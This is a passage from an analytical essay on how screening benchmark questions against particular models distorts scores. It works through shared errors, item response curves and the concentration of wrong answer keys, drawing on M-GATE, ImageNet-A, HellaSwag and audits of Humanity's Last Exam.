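| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | −0.01 |

A change of 0.11 in MCC corresponds to five or six percentage points of accuracy. The DeepSeek result is still +0.06 when the panel model is excluded, and the xAI result comes entirely from Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3, which were not used in the screening.

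These figures are rough. For most models the subsets should be harder than the full test, not easier as the paper describes them, because they leave out only sentences that at most one of the other four panel models got wrong. A positive figure can therefore mean that the scores of a developer's models fell less than those of other models, not that they rose.

This matters most for Meta. The only other Meta model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored exactly 0.00 in 14 of the 20 languages with the most digital resources. A model that gives the same answer to every sentence gets this score, and removing sentences hardly changes it. Llama 3.3 70B's relative gain of 0.12 probably reflects other models' losses more than errors it shares with Llama 4 Maverick.

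The figure for Google may be too low. Burkert and colleagues asked each linguist for at least five sentences that Gemini 3 Flash failed on, and these stay in the subset if two other panel models also failed on them. They also preferred sentences that more of the panel failed on, and they included Gemini 3 Flash in that count. They conclude that the panel's composition does not explain the scores of the leading Google and OpenAI models. That seems right, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on the test.

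### Shared errors

A screened test consists mostly of questions that the screening model got wrong, so models that share more of its errors lose more points. The covariance in the earlier formula measures this overlap in errors.

Suppose a screening model fails 400 of 1,000 candidate questions, and the builders keep those 400. Three other models also fail 400 of the 1,000 each, but they differ in how many of their failures they share with the screening model.

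| Model | Score on all 1,000 questions | Failures shared with the screening model | Score on the 400 kept questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close relative | 60% | 320 | 20% |
| Distant relative | 60% | 240 | 40% |
| Model with unrelated errors | 60% | 160 | 60% |

The three models are equally good on the full set, yet their scores on the kept questions are up to 40 points apart.

In the AFLite experiments, the weakest models scored slightly higher on MNLI, SNLI and SocialIQA when stronger models did the screening, which fits this account. One explanation Phang and colleagues offer is that weak models rely on simple shortcuts. A weak screening model keeps questions on which the shortcuts give the wrong answer, and other weak models fail those too. A stronger screening model answers them correctly, so the filter removes them.

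Models from different developers can make the same errors. Qwen3 235B has the lowest score on the M-GATE grammar test, −0.34, though its developer, Alibaba, had no model on the panel. On the Polish sentences it scored −0.86, which means it answered more than nine out of ten incorrectly. In a yes-or-no task, two models that are both wrong give the same answer, so a model that tends to agree with the panel will score below chance on sentences the panel got wrong.

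Burkert and colleagues suggest that such agreement arises because many of the linguists' sentences use mistakes that native speakers often make. Models from different developers learn from text where these mistakes are common, so they would come to accept them. Some of the overlap must also come from sentences that are hard for any model, or whose official answer is wrong. M-GATE's scores can't show how much each cause contributes.

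A strong model can still outscore most others on a test it helped to screen, even when screening lowers its score substantially. BERT-Large did so on HellaSwag, as did Gemini 3 Flash on the M-GATE grammar test, where it had the fifth-highest score of all configurations.

Screening tends to penalize the oldest models. Builders can screen only with models that exist when they write the questions, and these models and their relatives are usually the first to be scored. Four of the eight models in HLE's first results had been on its screening panel. Of the four oldest models tested on M-GATE (GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick), two were on its panel and the other two come from the same developers. A newer model with a different design or training data will usually share fewer errors with the panel, so it can score higher on the screened test even if it is no better at the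 skill being tested.

### Headroom or a measure of skill

Samuel Bowman, who also worked on the AFLite experiments, and George Dahl argue against this kind of test in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021). They accept that ordinary benchmarks have the problems that led researchers to adversarial filtering, but they think builders can solve those problems in a fixed test whose questions come from the same source as the training data. They say a benchmark should cover the full set of relevant language phenomena, have consistent labels, be large enough to detect real differences between models, and discourage the use of systems with harmful biases.

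The demand for full coverage, combined with the experiments, supports the following argument that scores on screened tests mislead.

1. People read a benchmark score as an estimate of how well a model performs some skill.
2. Such an estimate needs questions from the whole range of the skill, including the parts that models have already mastered.
3. Screening removes questions that the screening model answers correctly, so the kept set covers the mastered parts thinly or not at all.
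4. Which questions go depends on the screening model, so a model's score also reflects how many errors it shares with that model.
5. A score on a screened test is therefore a poor estimate of the skill, and a gap between two models may come from shared errors instead of a difference in skill.

The evidence for the third and fourth steps is good, although the size of the effect varies a lot between tests. Defenders of screening can accept both steps and still reject the first. They build these tests to leave room for improvement, often called headroom, not to estimate general skill. Burkert and colleagues say they chose the hardest sentences to keep the best models from bunching near the top of the scale. They list as a limitation that "Grammar scores are relative, not absolute" and warn readers not to treat the scores as a measure of how well models handle ordinary text.

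A screened test can separate strong models with far fewer questions than an unscreened one, because it leaves more room for their scores to differ. On the 541 easier sentences, four of the five configurations scored between 0.89 and 0.94, while on the screened test the same four ranged from 0.18 to 0.36. If one model gets 95% of an unscreened test right and another gets 96%, and their errors are unrelated, it takes about 3,400 questions for the gap to reach two standard errors. If a screen could isolate the tenth of the questions that contains all of both models' failures, the scores would be 50% and 60%, and about 200 of them would be enough.

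But this works only if screening affects both models equally. If one shares more errors with the screening model, the test will show the wrong gap between them or even rank them in the wrong order. Screening can also go too far. On MNLI and SNLI, when the strongest screening models were used, no model scored above about 45%. That left plenty of room for improvement, but the scores were so close together that the ranking meant little.

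Phang and colleagues still consider screening a reasonable way to build harder tests, as long as the questions cover the skill well. They advise researchers to evaluate a wide range of models and not to judge a test's difficulty by the scores of the models that screened it. They also suggest that using several screening models together might spread the penalty. M-GATE follows some of this advice. Its panel includes models from five developers, and two models must fail a question for it to be included. Even so, screening still seems to have lowered the scores of the DeepSeek and xAI models.

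The reply about headroom also depends on builders not drawing conclusions about the skill, but the M-GATE paper draws them. Its abstract contrasts models' competent translation with their near-chance scores on the grammar test and concludes that fluency and proficiency "come apart sharply". Part of that contrast comes from the selection, because the grammar sentences had to fool models to qualify, while the translation task only favours sentences that strong models had handled badly.

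Burkert and colleagues also advise against trusting current models as the only check on grammar where correctness is critical. The test supports that advice, because it contains thousands of sentences, checked by two linguists, that models misjudge. But it can't show how often models would make such mistakes in ordinary text.

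## Why the first gains look steep

A chart of the best score on a screened test often climbs steeply soon after the test's release. Part of the climb comes from better models. The rest depends on how hard the remaining questions are for newer models, and on whether the chart starts from a fresh run or from the screening run's score of zero.

### The item response curve

Exam designers describe an item by a curve that gives the chance of a right answer at every level of ability. The method assigns an ability to each test-taker and a difficulty to each item, both on the same scale. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, use it to study benchmarks for language models. The simplest version of the curve is:

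chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. That chance rises to 73% if the model's ability is one unit higher and 88% if it is two units higher, and falls to 27% or 12% if it is one or two units lower. The curve is steepest at 50% and flattens toward both ends, so a small gain in ability adds the most points when a model gets about half of the items right.

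Suppose a pool contains equal shares of easy, medium and hard items, with difficulties of −2, 0 and 2. The builders run a model of ability 0 on it once and discard the 88% of easy items, 50% of medium items and 12% of hard items that it gets right. The remaining half of the pool is 59% hard, 33% medium and 8% easy.

| Ability | Score on the pool | Score on the kept set |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 35% | 18% |
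| 0 (the screening model) | 50% | 31% in a fresh run, 0% in the screening run |
| 1 | 65% | 48% |
| 2 | 79% | 67% |
| 3 | 89% | 83% |

The score on the pool rises by 15 points from ability 0 to ability 1. On the kept set, it rises by 17 points from the re-run baseline. If the chart starts from the recorded zero instead, the rise is 48 points, 31 of which are regression to the mean.

The recorded zero also makes later progress seem to slow down. The next two gains on the kept set are 19 and 16 points, which look small on a chart that starts at zero because they follow one large jump, although each model is exactly one unit of ability above the last. A chart that starts from the re-run baseline is nearly a straight line. The recorded zero also ranks the screening model below the model of ability −1, which scores 18%.

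This calculation assumes that all uncertainty comes from luck within a run, so a model with a 50% chance on an item has a fresh 50% chance on every attempt. For a given set of curves, this assumption gives the largest possible regression to the mean. But a 50% chance could also mean that the model always solves half of the medium items and never solves the other half.

Suppose this is true of every model, and that a stronger model solves everything a weaker one does. The scores on the pool stay the same, but the kept set now contains only items the screening model can't solve, so that model and every weaker one score zero on it, even in a fresh run. Models of ability 1, 2 and 3 score 30%, 58% and 78%. The first gain is 30 points, twice the gain on the pool, because all the newly solved items are in the kept set, which is half the pool's size.

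The shape of the chart depends on why the screening model failed the questions. If its failures were all bad luck, scores rise smoothly as models approach and pass its ability level. But if it would fail the same questions every time, scores stay at zero up to that level and then rise sharply.

### The knee in ImageNet-A

A bend of this kind appears in image recognition. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A from 7,500 photographs that ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, got wrong. The photographs cover 200 of ImageNet's classes, such as dragonflies and sundials, so random guessing scores 0.5%.

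The team downloaded photographs that users of sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr had labelled. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph, and discarded the photograph if the classifiers got any crop right or if either version gave the right label more than 15% confidence. This left 8,925 of 81,413 dragonfly photographs. The team then limited how often any one error could appear, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a lynx, which left 1,452 dragonfly photographs. Graduate students picked 80 of these by hand, checking that each was clear and showed only one of the classes.

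DenseNet-121, a similar network not used in the filtering, scored about 2% on the finished set. Ordinary classifiers usually score 90% or more on normal ImageNet photographs of the same classes, and the team estimated human accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90%.

Luck has little effect on which photographs pass such a screen. A trained classifier normally gives the same answer whenever it sees the same image, and two classifiers had to fail on ten crops of each photograph. ImageNet-A should therefore behave more like the example with fixed failures than the one with luck.

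In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) plotted the scores of 204 image classifiers on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. Classifiers less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, so that part of the line is almost flat. Among the most accurate classifiers, each extra point on ImageNet went with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues call the bend between the flat and steep parts a "knee" and attribute most of it to the filtering used to build ImageNet-A.

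A test that was just very hard would also have a bend, at the point where classifiers start to score above chance. But it would be a strange coincidence if that point fell exactly at the classifier used for the filtering.

The filter explains only part of the eight-to-one slope. The best classifiers scored near the top of the scale on normal photographs, and the item response curve is flat there. On that curve, a gain in ability that adds one point at 90% adds almost three points at 50%, and a gain that adds one point at 95% adds about five at 50%. Strong classifiers would therefore have gained faster on any test where they scored in the middle of the range.

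The filter makes the slope steeper still. It kept 11% of the dragonfly photographs. If all the dragonflies that a better classifier newly recognised were among those, each point gained on the full download would become about nine points on the kept photographs. This is close to the slope that Taori and colleagues measured, but the two are only roughly comparable, because Taori and colleagues compared ImageNet-A with ImageNet rather than with the full download, and the ImageNet-A team selected further after the filter.

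Taori and colleagues also tested the classifiers on sets that nobody had filtered against a classifier. Accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on one of these, the replication ImageNet-v2, almost perfectly, and the trend line had no sudden change in slope. Early classifiers lost much less accuracy on ImageNet-v2 than on ImageNet-A, but later ones were slow to close the gap. In the best case, a classifier trained with 300 million additional images scored 7.5 points lower on ImageNet-v2 than on ImageNet, when the trend predicted a loss of 8.6. Taori and colleagues concluded that adversarial filtering does not necessarily make a test harder in the long run.

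This seems to contradict Hendrycks and colleagues, who emphasised that their photographs also fooled classifiers not used in the filtering, and took this as evidence that the classifiers share weaknesses. Both findings can be right, because the weaknesses were common to the networks of the time and later designs had fewer of them. Hendrycks and colleagues found that multiplying the training data by ten raised accuracy by less than 10%, while better network designs were more promising.

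Taori and colleagues see the same pattern in SWAG, where BERT raised the best score from 59% to 86% two months after publication. They take this as more evidence that filtering can produce a test that is hard only for existing types of model. SWAG is a weaker example than ImageNet-A, because much of BERT's gain came from stylistic cues.

### Later scores on language tests

The published scores on screened language tests are harder to interpret, because the models were not the only thing that changed.

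When HellaSwag was released in 2019, the best model, BERT-Large, scored 47.3%. By 2025, Zhou and colleagues counted HellaSwag among the tests that had become comparatively easy, along with MMLU, whose builders had not selected questions by model failure. The researchers fitted item response curves to the answers of 12 language models on 11 benchmarks. The most difficult items rarely had a difficulty above 1, while top models such as DeepSeek-V3 had abilities well above 3. On a simple item response curve, a model whose ability is two units above an item's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly. That percentage is only a rough guide here, because the researchers' curve also had a floor for guessing and a ceiling that can be below 100%, for instance when the answer key is wrong. With only 12 models, the estimate for any single item is also uncertain.

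The 2019 and 2025 scores are not directly comparable, because the 2019 models had trained on HellaSwag's training questions, whereas Zhou and colleagues tested general-purpose models. That difference should, if anything, have lowered the later scores, unless HellaSwag questions had leaked into the later models' training data. Zhou and colleagues suspect that many of the benchmark items they studied leaked in this way.

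Adversarial NLI shows how much the training setup can matter. A chart of the first round could have risen from BERT's guaranteed score of zero to RoBERTa's 73.8% before anyone outside the project had seen the test. RoBERTa was a better model, but it had also trained on data from all three rounds. About half of the models that Phang and colleagues tested without such training performed at chance on the same questions.

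RoBERTa scored 29 points lower on the third round's questions, which copies of RoBERTa had screened. That round also used new kinds of passages, so it is impossible to say how much of the drop comes from the screening.

WinoGrande's best score started high, at 79.1% in 2019, and rose to 91.2% by 2022. The share of wrong answers fell by more than half, although a 12-point gain doesn't look dramatic on a chart.

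HLE has the best-documented series of scores. It starts with o1's 8.0% in a fresh run, and the best score about a year later was 38.3%, according to Stanford HAI. On the leaderboard that Phan and colleagues publish, the top score in autumn 2026 was 54.8%, with a margin of error of about two points. The best score rose by roughly 30 points in the first year and by another 16 or 17 by autumn 2026.

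Three kinds of change could affect this series:

- **The questions.** When the organisers removed faulty and easily searched questions in April 2025, they replaced some of them from a reserve, but scores stayed similar. Some published HLE scores cover only the questions without images, which made little difference for o1 (7.8% instead of 8.0%) but could matter more for a model that reads images badly.
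- **The tools.** A search tool lets a model answer some questions that it would otherwise get wrong, so a score with search does not belong in the same series as a score without it.
- **The evaluation.** The leaderboard uses the same judge model for everyone and sets the temperature to 0 where a model allows it. The 38.3% that Stanford HAI reported is not among the leaderboard's scores, where the nearest is 37.5%, so it probably comes from a separate evaluation. A difference of that size is too small to change the trend.

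None of these changes comes close to explaining a gain of 47 points. Regression to the mean doesn't explain it either, because the series starts from a fresh run. Most of the gain must come from questions that newer models can answer and o1 could not. The gain would have been smaller on all the submitted questions, but how much smaller is unknown.

In September 2026, the organisers released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a second test that began as a copy of HLE and that they continue to correct. They replaced some easy questions with harder ones from their private stock, which amounts to another round of screening and should lower scores. Correcting faulty questions should raise them. A chart that switches from HLE to HLE-Rolling partway through will therefore mix both effects with progress in the models, although the organisers describe HLE-Rolling as a "seamless migration path" for when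 HLE stops being useful.

The leaderboard also shows a narrowing gap between models' stated confidence and their accuracy, which comes partly from the low starting scores. The typical gap was around 80 points or more for most models at release, and 39 points for the leading model in autumn 2026. But if a model always states 94% confidence, its gap shrinks from 86 points to 39 when its accuracy rises from 8% to 55%, even if it gets no better at judging its own answers. The leading model's figures fit this pattern. The second-place model has an accuracy of 46.5% and a gap of 20 points, so its average stated confidence can be at most about 67%, and it probably is better at recognising what it doesn't know.

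### Steep gains on tests that nobody screened

If screening questions against models were the main cause of steep gains, scores on tests without it should have risen more slowly. Vendrow and colleagues list release scores and later scores for five popular tests, none of which required a model to fail a question before it was included, although GPQA's builders tested its questions on people.

| Test | Year of release | Score at release | Score by January 2025 |
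|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 2020 | 48.9% | 92.3% |
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic problems) | 2021 | 43.8% | 93.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2021 | about 34% | 96.8% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 2021 | 6.9% | 94.8% |
| GPQA (science) | 2023 | 38.8% | 79.7% |

Vendrow and colleagues list 6.2% as the release score for MATH, but one of the smaller models got that score. The best score in the original paper was 6.9%.

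GPQA gained 41 points in at most two years, about as fast as HLE's 47 points in under two years. MATH gained 88 points in less than four years, from a start as low as HLE's. A steep rise from a score near zero therefore does not prove that selection caused it.

MATH scores started low because the problems were hard for the models of the time, not because the problems had been screened against a model. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) takes 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions and describes no step of running a model and keeping the problems it failed. The problems were hard for many people too. A computer science doctoral student who did not like mathematics solved 8 of 20 in an hour without a calculator, and a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist solved 18.

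At the time, progress on MATH looked almost flat. Hendrycks and colleagues trained four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on other mathematics material and then tested them. The score rose from 5.4% for the smallest (0.1 billion parameters) to 6.9% for the largest (1.5 billion). GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters but without the extra training, scored 5.2%. The team calculated that if the trend continued, a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, which they called impractical, and concluded that progress would require new algorithms.

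The estimate is easy to reproduce. The largest GPT-2 has 15 times as many parameters as the smallest and scores 1.5 points higher, a gain of about 1.3 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, going from 6.9% to 40% would take another 26 tenfold increases.

This forecast extends a straight line through the first scores, which is too pessimistic because a gain in ability adds few points near the bottom of the item response curve. A better method is to extend the trend in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers), because a steady gain in ability produces a steady gain in log-odds on items of equal difficulty. This method predicts that a model would need about 10¹⁹ parameters to score 40%. That is much less than the straight-line estimate of 10³⁵ but still absurdly large, so the shape of the curve explains only part of the error.

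The rest came from changes in how developers built and used models, much as the team had predicted. In 2021, models did worse on MATH when they wrote out their own solution steps before answering. The 94.8% in the table is the score of o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason step by step. A chart of MATH scores therefore compares models that answered at once with models that worked the problem out first.

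These comparisons don't show that HLE's gains would have been just as steep without the screen. On MATH, a rise of this kind came entirely from better models, but HLE's may have come partly from the screen. Isolating the effect of screening would require the same models' scores on an unscreened test of the same skill, including scores from models weaker than the ones that did the screening. Taori and colleagues had such scores for ImageNet-A, so the knee they found is better evidence than any chart of scores over time.

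### When the scores start flat

Screening can also leave items so hard that the first gains look small. For example, suppose half the items in a pool have difficulty −4 and the other half 4. The builders again screen the pool with one run of a model of ability 0, and all uncertainty again comes from luck.

| Ability | Score on the pool | Score on the kept set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the screening model, re-run) | 50% | 4% |
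| 1 | 52% | 6% |
| 2 | 56% | 14% |
| 3 | 63% | 28% |
| 4 | 75% | 51% |

The screen removes nearly all the easy items and few of the hard ones, so the first unit of ability adds 3 points on the kept set and the fourth adds 23. A straight line extended from the first step would predict a score of about 15% at ability 4, but the model scores 51%. Starting the chart from the recorded zero makes little difference here, because the screening model rarely fails an easy item by bad luck.

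Phang and colleagues tested models on screened MultiNLI questions and on the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, and the models' scores were bunched near chance. The leading models' scores on the hardest M-GATE sentences were also bunched near chance. However, these results compare different models at one time rather than successive models over the years.

HLE's leaderboard is also crowded at the low end, with 22 of its 55 entries below 10%. The margin of error there is about one point, so many of the differences between neighbouring entries are meaningless. Some of those models surely differ in ability by more than their scores suggest. Once models became good enough to leave this range, their scores spread out quickly.

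How strict a filter is does not reliably predict whether scores will start flat. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues noted that filters for language tests usually remove only the easiest items, whereas their filter for ImageNet-A kept only the hardest. Scores on ImageNet-A soon climbed anyway, because the photographs were the hardest for ResNet-50 and later networks had different weaknesses. The problems in MATH, by contrast, were hard for every language model of 2021, and making the models bigger barely helped.

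Builders can't tell these cases apart by looking only at the screening model's failures. Testing a few models with different designs before release would help, but only as far as their weaknesses differ. The photographs in ImageNet-A were mainly hard for classifiers of DenseNet-121's generation, but that model's score of about 2% made them look hard for classifiers in general.

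## Wrong answer keys that screening concentrates

Some of the items that a screening model fails have wrong official answers, so no later model can get credit for answering them correctly. Screening keeps these items even when the model answers correctly, because the grader marks the answer wrong. It keeps a correctly keyed item only if the model gets it wrong. Screening therefore keeps nearly all the wrongly keyed items in a pool but only some of the correctly keyed ones.

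Suppose that 5 of 100 candidate items have a wrong answer key, and that the screening model correctly answers 80% of the other 95. The screen discards those 76 items and keeps the 19 that the model failed and the 5 with a wrong key. Those same 5 items now make up 21% of the set, up from 5%.

The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, which tells how much a piece of evidence (here, that the model failed the item) should change the probability of a possible cause. Let w be the share of wrong keys in the pool and a the model's accuracy on the sound items. Then:

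share of wrong keys in the kept set = w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − a))

The denominator is the share of the pool that passes the screen. The error rate in the kept set is therefore the error rate in the pool divided by the pass rate, which in the example is 5% divided by 24%. The better the screening model, the fewer sound items pass and the larger the share of wrong keys:

| Model's accuracy on sound items | Sound items kept | Wrongly keyed items kept | Share of wrong keys |
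|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76 | 5 | 6% |
| 50% | 47.5 | 5 | 10% |
| 80% | 19 | 5 | 21% |
| 95% | 4.75 | 5 | 51% |

The formula assumes that models never give the same wrong answer as the key. In practice they sometimes do, especially if the question's writer made a common mistake, and the screen then discards the item.

Stricter screening raises the share of items with wrong answer keys. In the earlier pool of 1,000 items, requiring one failed run kept 400 items, and requiring three kept 325. If 50 of the items that the model never "solved" had wrong keys, they would make up 12.5% of the items kept after one run and 15.4% after three. Repeating the run removes sound items that the model failed by bad luck, but not wrongly keyed items, which the model fails every time.

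HLE's pass rate could be anywhere from 19% to 100%, so before any reviewer saw the questions, its screen could have had any effect from leaving the error rate unchanged to multiplying it by about five.

### Annotator agreement after filtering

The AFLite experiments on MNLI and SNLI provide a controlled comparison, because the pool and the human labels stayed the same while the screening model changed. Five crowd workers had labelled each test item. Both tests include only items for which at least three workers chose the same label, and that label is the key.

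Phang and colleagues found that the stronger the screening model, the less often the workers had agreed on the items it kept. Items discarded in the first round had consistently high agreement, whichever model did the screening. Stronger models leaving fewer items doesn't explain the trend, since on these two tests the number of kept items didn't fall steadily as the models got stronger. According to the paper, using several screening models together wouldn't help, because every model had this effect.

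Bayes' rule predicts this pattern, but low agreement does not prove that a key is wrong. If the workers split three to two, some may have been careless with a hard item, the sentence may have two reasonable readings, or the majority may be mistaken. Phang and colleagues could not tell which. Any of these can lower a model's score, but a test builder wants only the first kind of difficulty.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

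HLE's organisers, Phan and colleagues, estimate an expert disagreement rate of 15.4%, based on 300-question audits. In a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the rate was about 18%. It rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed.

The review of those subjects followed an outside audit by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents that search scientific literature. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), FutureHouse used one of these agents and independent experts to examine the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set called HLE Bio/Chem Gold (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology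 answers are wrong*).

FutureHouse's figure is close to the organisers' 25%, so much of the apparent dispute between 18% and 29% may be about how many experts must object. FutureHouse's method can also flag correct answers as wrong, because a paper that contradicts an answer can itself be wrong, and an agent that searches the literature may find a contradiction that applies only under different conditions. The results do not carry over to the rest of HLE, because many biology questions depend on published findings that later work can overturn, which is rarely true of a mathematics problem.

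In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (September 2026), Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues wanted to test whether models can find mistakes in other models' reasoning, so they needed questions with reliable answers. They started with 228 HLE questions in physics and related fields. They removed 50 with images, then 34 that were multiple-choice, then 45 that they judged by hand not to need several steps of physical reasoning. Of the 99 left, 16 had official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

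Yeadon and colleagues also dropped 11 questions during labelling because these were inconsistent, too loosely specified or open to more than one defensible answer. One question about metal fatigue required a value for the maximum number of load cycles. The key assumed 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard. Of the 79 questions they used, 14 had corrected keys. Together with the 11 they dropped, this means at least 25 of the 99 had a serious flaw.

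These 99 questions are not typical of HLE, or even of its physics questions. The selection favoured long derivations, which give the question writer more chances to make a mistake. But Yeadon and colleagues did not choose questions based on whether models had failed them. In that respect their sample is fairer than the one in the physics audit by Ansari and colleagues, who examined only questions that a leading model had failed in every attempt. Auditing only failed questions repeats the original screening and concentrates the errors further.

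The largest audit, *HLE-Verified*, covers all 2,500 questions. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts judge each question, official answer and reference solution. They also ran several leading models on each question eight times and compared the answers with the key. In-house experts then made a cautious final decision, accepting 668 questions unchanged.

In a second stage, two expert teams independently proposed repairs to questions that seemed fixable, and the in-house experts chose between the repairs or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain because settling them would take more expertise, more sources, or an assumption the question does not state. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can check answers objectively. In other fields, questions are therefore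 often labelled "uncertain" because nobody could confirm the answer, not because anyone found a fault.

Only 27% of the questions passed unchanged, but many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the reference solution, which the standard scoring ignores, so the share of wrong keys is below 73%. The scores that Zhai and colleagues report for text questions before and after the revision give a better estimate. Comparing the gain on the whole set with the gain on the questions whose wording or key had changed implies that those questions were about 26% of the set. Some of the changes fixed formatting or notation, so the share of wrong keys is probably lower than that, not counting any among the uncertain questions.

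### Audits of HellaSwag

HellaSwag's right endings come from the original texts, so its answer key doesn't depend on a writer solving each question correctly. But a generated ending that is marked wrong can be just as good as the original, and the filter makes this error more common because it selects convincing endings.

In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 questions in the public set that researchers normally use as the test. The model flagged 1.1% for having the wrong answer marked as best and 8.0% for having several correct answers. It flagged both problems more often in the video captions (1.7% and 11.7%) than in the WikiHow passages (0.9% and 6.2%).

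Two sets of human annotations on a smaller sample agreed with Gemini's about as well as they agreed with each other. Even so, 1.1% may be too low, because the prompt identified the official answer. This helped Gemini work out what each question was meant to test, but it may also have made Gemini less likely to reject that answer.

Chizhov and colleagues also mention a 2023 blog post by Edwin Chen, who checked 300 HellaSwag questions and estimated that 36% of the whole set contains errors. That figure can't be compared with 1.1% or 8.0%, because Chizhov and colleagues count language errors and nonsensical text separately from wrong answers. Far more than 36% of the questions have at least one flaw on their wider list. For example, 85% have wrong endings with wildly implausible wording, such as an instruction to use "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats".

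Flaws like that don't lower a modern model's score. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, scored 62% on HellaSwag overall, 59% on questions with language errors in the prompt, and 65% on those with language errors in the wrong endings. Across the models tested, about 68% of predictions stayed the same after the researchers removed the prompt. Bad writing in HellaSwag often helps the model, though it can lose a point when a question has a second correct ending.

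### How much the screen contributes

None of these audits shows that screening caused the errors, because nobody has audited the questions that the screens discarded. Ríos attributes FutureHouse's result to the way HLE selected its questions, and the arithmetic supports this. But correct answer keys for expert questions are hard to write under any procedure. FrontierMath also needed many corrections, although its announced rules did not require a model to fail its questions.

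Easier questions have fewer errors. Chizhov and colleagues cite an estimate by Vendrow and colleagues that at least 5% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems contain a serious error. HLE's error rate is several times higher, but its questions are also far more difficult, so comparing the two test sets cannot separate the effect of screening from that of difficulty. An audit of a few hundred rejected HLE submissions could separate them. If screening concentrated the errors, the rejected questions should have wrong answer keys less often than questions of similar difficulty that passed.

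### A lower maximum and a jump after correction

In the example with 24 kept items, a model that answers all 19 sound items correctly scores 79%, the maximum for a model with perfect knowledge unless it happens to match a wrong key. A model that can answer half of the sound items scores 40% instead of 50%. Wrong keys therefore lower the first scores and shrink later gains by the same proportion, which partly offsets the steeper rise that screening causes. Scores would then level off below 80%, which a reader could easily mistake for a limit of the models.

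Suppose the builders now correct the five keys. These items passed the screen because their keys were wrong, so they may not be hard. If the model that scored 40% gets four of them right, its score rises to 56%. Deleting the five items instead would raise it to 50%. The screening model had also answered about four of the five correctly, so regrading its saved answers would raise its recorded score from zero to 17%.

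The scores from *HLE-Verified* show a jump of this kind. Each score is an average over five runs on the text questions. The last column is an estimate that assumes the changed questions make up 26% of the set.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised | Unchanged questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
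| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

The same models gained 8 to 12 points on the full set, about half or more of the rise in the best HLE score between the end of the benchmark's first year and autumn 2026. A chart that switched from the original to the revised version would show this gain even if no model had improved. The models' ranking hardly changed, so the errors distorted the scores more than the order.

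After revision, most of the models did clearly better on the changed questions than on the unchanged ones. Grok 4.1 Fast, the weakest model, scored 43% on the changed questions and about 24% on the unchanged ones. We would expect this gap from the Bayes argument if many of the changed questions were fairly easy and had entered the test only because their answer keys were wrong.

Two other explanations are possible. The unchanged group includes many of the uncertain questions, some of which probably still have wrong keys. The auditors also used model answers to find suspect questions and suggest repairs, which could have biased the new keys toward answers that models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions, but the paper has no check that would rule this out. Most of the auditors work for Alibaba, which develops Qwen, though Qwen3-Max gained no more than the other models.

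Corrections also make models look less overconfident. A model that answers a wrongly keyed question correctly and with high confidence appears wrong and overconfident. On the revised HLE, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 7 to 10 points smaller for every model in the table. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's gap fell from 63 to 28 points.

The true maximum score on HLE is unknown. It would be about 85% if every disputed answer in the organisers' estimate were wrong. If Yeadon and colleagues had kept the original keys for their 79 physics questions, the maximum on those questions would have been 82%. The leading score in autumn 2026, 54.8%, is well below both figures, so wrong keys can't yet be stopping the best models from improving. A score clearly above the maximum would be a warning sign, because a model can match many wrong keys only if it makes the same mistakes as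 the question writers or has seen the official answers.

### When disagreement is real

Experts and crowd workers also disagree because some questions have more than one reasonable answer. Phang and colleagues cite research on natural language inference that found people can differ over a label without anyone making a mistake. They argue that such items are worth keeping if the scoring reflects the disagreement.

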